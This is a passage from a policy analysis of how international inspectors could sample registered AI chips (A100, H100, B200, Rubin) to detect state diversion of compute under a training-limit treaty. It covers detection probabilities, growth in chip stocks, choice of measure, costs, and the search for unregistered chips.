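The choice of M affects the inspectors' workload much more than the choice of rule does. An M of 10,000 H100-equivalents suits a high training limit. That many H100s, running at 8 bits and 50 percent utilization, would take 117 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could repeat the checks every three months, for a total of about 8,200 a year, and expect at least one round to fall during the run.

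The same chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, which is too short for any realistic schedule of visits, so inspectors would have to look for smaller diversions. About 780 H100-equivalents could reach that limit in 30 days at 16 bits, and inspectors would need about 26,400 checks a month to have a 95 percent chance of catching a diversion of that size. The division of checks among generations would stay the same.

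A country with fewer chips needs fewer checks. For the example country with 60,000 A100s and 10,000 B200s, the number to check under the formula is six A100s and seven B200s if M is 10,000. These numbers are small because a violator would have to remove nearly a quarter of the country's capacity. If M is 780, they rise to 73 A100s and 87 B200s.

### Checks that can fail

The proof assumes that a check on a diverted chip always reveals the diversion. Without that assumption, a violator can sometimes lower the chance of detection by diverting a mix of types. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) models an enrichment plant that stores depleted, natural and enriched uranium, using invented but realistic figures. A violator who takes a significant quantity from only one type of material faces at least a 13.2 percent chance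 of detection. Taking a fifth of it from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched lowers the chance to 11.2 percent. In a plutonium example, mixing lowers the chance from 90.8 to 84.6 percent.

Much of the fall in the uranium example comes from the size of the cylinders. One enriched cylinder contains four-fifths of a significant quantity, so a violator using only enriched uranium has to tamper with two. A violator who makes up the difference with depleted uranium has to tamper with only one enriched cylinder. This trick doesn't help with chips, because a violator needs thousands of them from any generation.

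The other cause does apply to chips. Instruments can miss a cylinder that has lost only part of its contents, just as a count of chips misses forbidden use that happens only part of the time. The 95 percent figure doesn't apply to that kind of violation unless inspectors also check how the chips are used.

A100s may also be easier to fake or borrow than newer chips. If inspectors recognize a fake or borrowed A100 only half the time, their chance of catching a violator who diverts A100s falls from 95 to 78 percent. To restore it, they would have to double their A100 checks to 189. More generally, inspectors should divide each generation's capacity by the chance that a check on it works, and allocate checks in proportion to the result.

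Another option, proposed in MIRI's draft by Scher and colleagues, is to require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot adequately verify, and to have inspectors or approved instruments confirm that the chips stay off. Owners would accept this more easily for A100s than for B200s, since they would give up less computing. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had removed the chips.

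### Adding a generation

Now suppose the owners add 1.7 million Rubins. At 16 bits, these have about as much capacity as all the existing chips, so the total doubles.

| Chip | Checks before | After, with no extra checks | After, with 95% restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 94 | 47 | 94 |
| H100 | 599 | 300 | 599 |
| B200 | 1,363 | 681 | 1,363 |
| Rubin | – | 1,028 | 2,055 |
| All | 2,056 | 2,056 | 4,111 |
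| Chance of detection | 95% | 78% | 95% |

If inspectors make no extra checks, they have to spread the existing ones over twice the capacity. For any growth in capacity by a factor g,

new chance of detection = 1 − 0.05^(1/g)

With g equal to 2, that is 78 percent. The loss may look modest, but it could matter a lot for deterrence. Parshall uses a simple condition in which a rational violator cheats only if

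chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

With a 95 percent chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 19 times the penalty. At 78 percent, the gain needs to be only about three and a half times the penalty. A government that expected a decisive advantage from a secret model might well see the gain as that large.

To restore 95 percent, inspectors have to double the total number of checks, and all the new ones go to the Rubins. They cannot move any checks from the older chips, because the arrival of a Rubin does not make an A100 less useful to a violator. Only the certified destruction of chips reduces the number of checks needed. If owners destroyed half the A100s under supervision, inspectors could cut the A100 checks from 94 to 47.

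Dropping the A100s from inspection would cut only 94 of the 4,111 checks, or about 2 percent. It would leave 315,000 H100-equivalents unchecked, enough for 31 diversions of the size inspectors are trying to catch.

A treaty could safely end sampling for a generation once its remaining capacity is below about 3 percent of M, provided that inspectors have seen the rest of that generation's chips destroyed. If 10,000 A100s remained unchecked, a violator could take them all without risk, gaining 3,150 H100-equivalents. The violator would then need only 6,850 more from other generations, which would lower the chance of detection to 87 percent. If only 1,000 A100s remained, the chance would be 94.5 percent.

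### If production continues, and if it stops

As production continues, older chips make up a shrinking share of the work, even though inspectors check just as many of them. The table assumes that capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the latest rate for the world's stock, and that no owner destroys any chips.

| Years from now | Checks needed for 95% | A100s' share of them | Chance of detection with 2,056 checks |
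|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,056 | 4.6% | 95% |
| 1 | 5,300 | 1.8% | 68% |
| 2 | 13,900 | 0.7% | 36% |
| 3 | 36,100 | 0.3% | 16% |

The A100s need 94 checks in every row, so inspectors cannot stop checking them. The turnover rule, which moves effort to new chips as their share of capacity rises, still gives the correct shares of effort.

The turnover rule does work for a treaty concerned with relative danger. If the aim is to keep a violator from catching up with the leading developers, M can grow with the frontier. If M also grows 2.6-fold a year, the total stays at 2,056 and the A100 checks fall from 94 to 36 after one year and 14 after two.

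If the treaty halts production, A100s keep 5 percent of the checks, H100s 29 percent and B200s 66 percent until owners start destroying worn-out chips. The total stays at 2,056 checks until then and declines afterward. If the treaty allows replacements with the same capacity as the destroyed chips, the total does not change, but checks gradually move to the newer models.

An inspectorate that can manage 2,056 checks in a round may not be able to manage 36,100. This is a practical reason for any treaty with a fixed training limit to limit chip production too, because otherwise the inspectorate would have to grow as fast as the chip industry.

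### Other ways to measure a chip

The allocation depends on how much each chip counts, and developers' methods could change that. In the table, M stays at the capacity or memory of 10,000 H100s while the measure varies. In the 8-bit and 4-bit rows, chips that cannot train in the row's format use the shortest format they can, which is 16 bits for the A100.

| Measure | A100 checks | H100 checks | B200 checks | Total | B200 sampling rate compared with A100 |
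|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 94 | 599 | 1,363 | 2,056 | 7 times |
| 8-bit training speed | 47 | 599 | 1,362 | 2,008 | 14 times |
| 4-bit training speed | 47 | 599 | 2,723 | 3,369 | 29 times |
| Memory | 300 | 599 | 1,348 | 2,247 | 2 times |

The A100 figure varies most between measures, from 47 checks to 300. But even 300 is a small part of the total, so negotiators have less reason to argue over the measure than they might think from the last column. They could take the highest figure in each column and make 300, 599 and 2,723 checks. That would guarantee at least 95 percent by all four measures, but it would take 76 percent more work than the 16-bit allocation. Without the 4-bit row, the same compromise would add only 10 percent.

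The inspection effort in the 4-bit row would make sense only if developers can train equally good models in that format. If they can, a B200 is twice as useful to a violator as the 8-bit row implies, and inspectors who ignored this would have only a 78 percent chance of catching a diversion of B200s.

### Expensive visits, and racks instead of chips

Checking an A100 may cost more than checking a B200. Suppose a visit costs $12,000, the A100s are at sites of 100 chips each, and the B200s are in 200 halls of 10,000 chips each. Nearly all of the 94 A100s in the sample would be at different sites, so checking each one would cost about $12,000. At the B200 halls, inspectors could check about seven sampled chips per visit, for under $1,800 per chip.

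According to the IAEA, unequal costs do not change the division once inspectors have fixed M and b, so they are not a reason to check fewer A100s and more B200s. If inspectors did fewer of the expensive checks, a violator would divert the chips they were avoiding.

Inspectors could instead use a cheaper method for those checks, such as the mail-in inspections that Avellar and Grunewald propose, which would suit a sample of 94 scattered A100s. Officials could lend owners replacements from a reserve stock to limit disruption. The receiving offices would need secure storage and staff trained to identify chips, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion.

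Inspectors might also prefer to sample whole servers or racks, which hardly changes the number of checks. Two million B200s would fill about 27,800 racks of 72, and the formula gives 1,330 rack checks, compared with 1,363 for single chips. Counting all 72 chips in a rack takes longer, but it makes inspectors much more likely to catch someone who has removed a few chips from each of many racks.

A whole data center is too large a unit for sampling. A hall with 10,000 B200s holds 22,750 H100-equivalents, so a violator could take all the chips it needs from one hall and leave more than half in place. Inspectors would have to sample servers inside the hall. They should also give servers with more capacity a higher chance of being checked, since an eight-chip B200 server has as much capacity as seven eight-chip A100 servers.

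### Better training methods

If developers learn to train the same model with less computing, a violator needs fewer chips. A treaty that aims to prevent a fixed level of capability then needs a lower M. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, M would fall from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two.

If the stock did not grow, the total number of checks would rise from 2,056 to 6,200 and then 18,500. Checks on A100s would rise from 94 to 283 and then 849, so inspectors would check old chips more often as they aged. If the stock also grew 2.6-fold a year, the total would rise almost eightfold in the first year.

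A treaty might slow this improvement by restricting research. Parshall, following a study by Robi Rahman, assumes that methods would improve by 50 percent a year under an agreement like MIRI's. At that rate, the total would reach only about 4,600 checks after two years if the stock did not grow. Nobody has tested whether such restrictions would work, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in training methods among the core difficulties of verification.

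If better methods help every chip equally, the division of checks among generations stays the same, but some methods may help certain chips more than others. A method that depends on 4-bit arithmetic would shift checks toward Blackwell and Rubin, while one that needs a lot of memory for each operation would shift them toward the A100.

### The search for unregistered chips

Inspectors draw every sample from the register, so these checks cannot find unregistered chips. Raising the chance of detection from 95 to 99 percent would take 1,100 more checks and would still not reveal a violator's 10,000 unregistered H100s. The search for unregistered chips therefore needs its own budget.

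Nuclear inspectors have had trouble setting such a budget. Listner, Canty and colleagues observe in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* that inspectorates can calculate their chance of catching a diversion at a declared facility but have avoided estimating their chance of detecting secret ones. That makes it hard to justify taking money from ordinary inspections to pay for the search.

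They suggest four ways to estimate the missing number, and all have serious weaknesses:

- Assume that a full search works as well as full inspections do at declared sites, which they put at 90 percent, and that half a search works half as well. This is simple, but almost impossible to validate.
- Work out what evidence a secret facility would leave and how likely analysts are to raise the alarm. This requires a prior probability that the country is cheating. Using the same one for every country would avoid discrimination but hardly be realistic.
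- Count past successes and failures. There have been few known violations to count.
- Estimate the errors at each stage of intelligence work, from planning to reporting, and combine them. Someone still has to estimate the error at every stage.

A rough estimate would still help an inspectorate decide where to spend its next dollar. If it believes its search would find a secret cluster only 30 percent of the time, more checks on registered chips are a poor use of money, since a violator would choose the secret cluster.

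Random sampling can help inspectors find hidden chips if they have a list of places where the chips might be. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide a cluster of 16 H100s. To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years, a violator would need about 130 such clusters. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one by visiting fewer than 3,000 random sites a year. But a run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. Both figures assume that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips.

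Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips through the supply chain than on looking for secret data centers. For chips already sold, inspectors would therefore start with those that appear in sales records but not in the register.

Suppose the sales records for the invented stock show 200,000 more A100s, 100,000 more H100s and 80,000 more B200s than the register. More than half the missing chips are A100s, but they account for only 18 percent of the missing capacity, while the B200s account for 53 percent. Searchers should divide their effort mostly by missing capacity, after allowing for innocent explanations. If they have good evidence that half the missing A100s were scrapped, the other half still amounts to 31,500 H100-equivalents, enough for three diversions of the size in the example.

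### When to recalculate

A treaty could put the formula, the chance of detection and the rule for setting M in its main text, and let inspectors recalculate the number of checks. Avenhaus and Kilgour found that fixing limits in advance on how an inspector distributes effort can be significantly inefficient, which is a reason not to write a quota for each chip generation into the treaty.

Under MIRI's draft, countries would update the register at least every 90 days, so inspectors could recalculate every quarter. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the chance of detection would fall from 95 to about 91 percent before each recalculation. If inspectors recalculated only once a year, it would fall to 68 percent.

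Some events should also trigger a review as soon as they happen:

- A new product reaches the register in quantity. Inspectors should start sampling it when its registered capacity passes M, which takes about 2,500 Rubins. If they waited until it made up 1 percent of the invented stock, there would already be 17,000.
- Inspectors certify the destruction of a large number of chips. They can then reduce the checks on that generation in proportion.
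- Training practice changes. If developers train leading models in a shorter number format, or with methods that depend more on memory, inspectors should recalculate how much each chip counts. If the same capability takes less computing, they should lower M.

Changes in training practice would cause the most disputes, because governments would disagree about the evidence and some would gain from a delay. While they argued, inspectors could use the higher of the old and new figures for each generation. They would make some unnecessary checks, but no generation would get too few.
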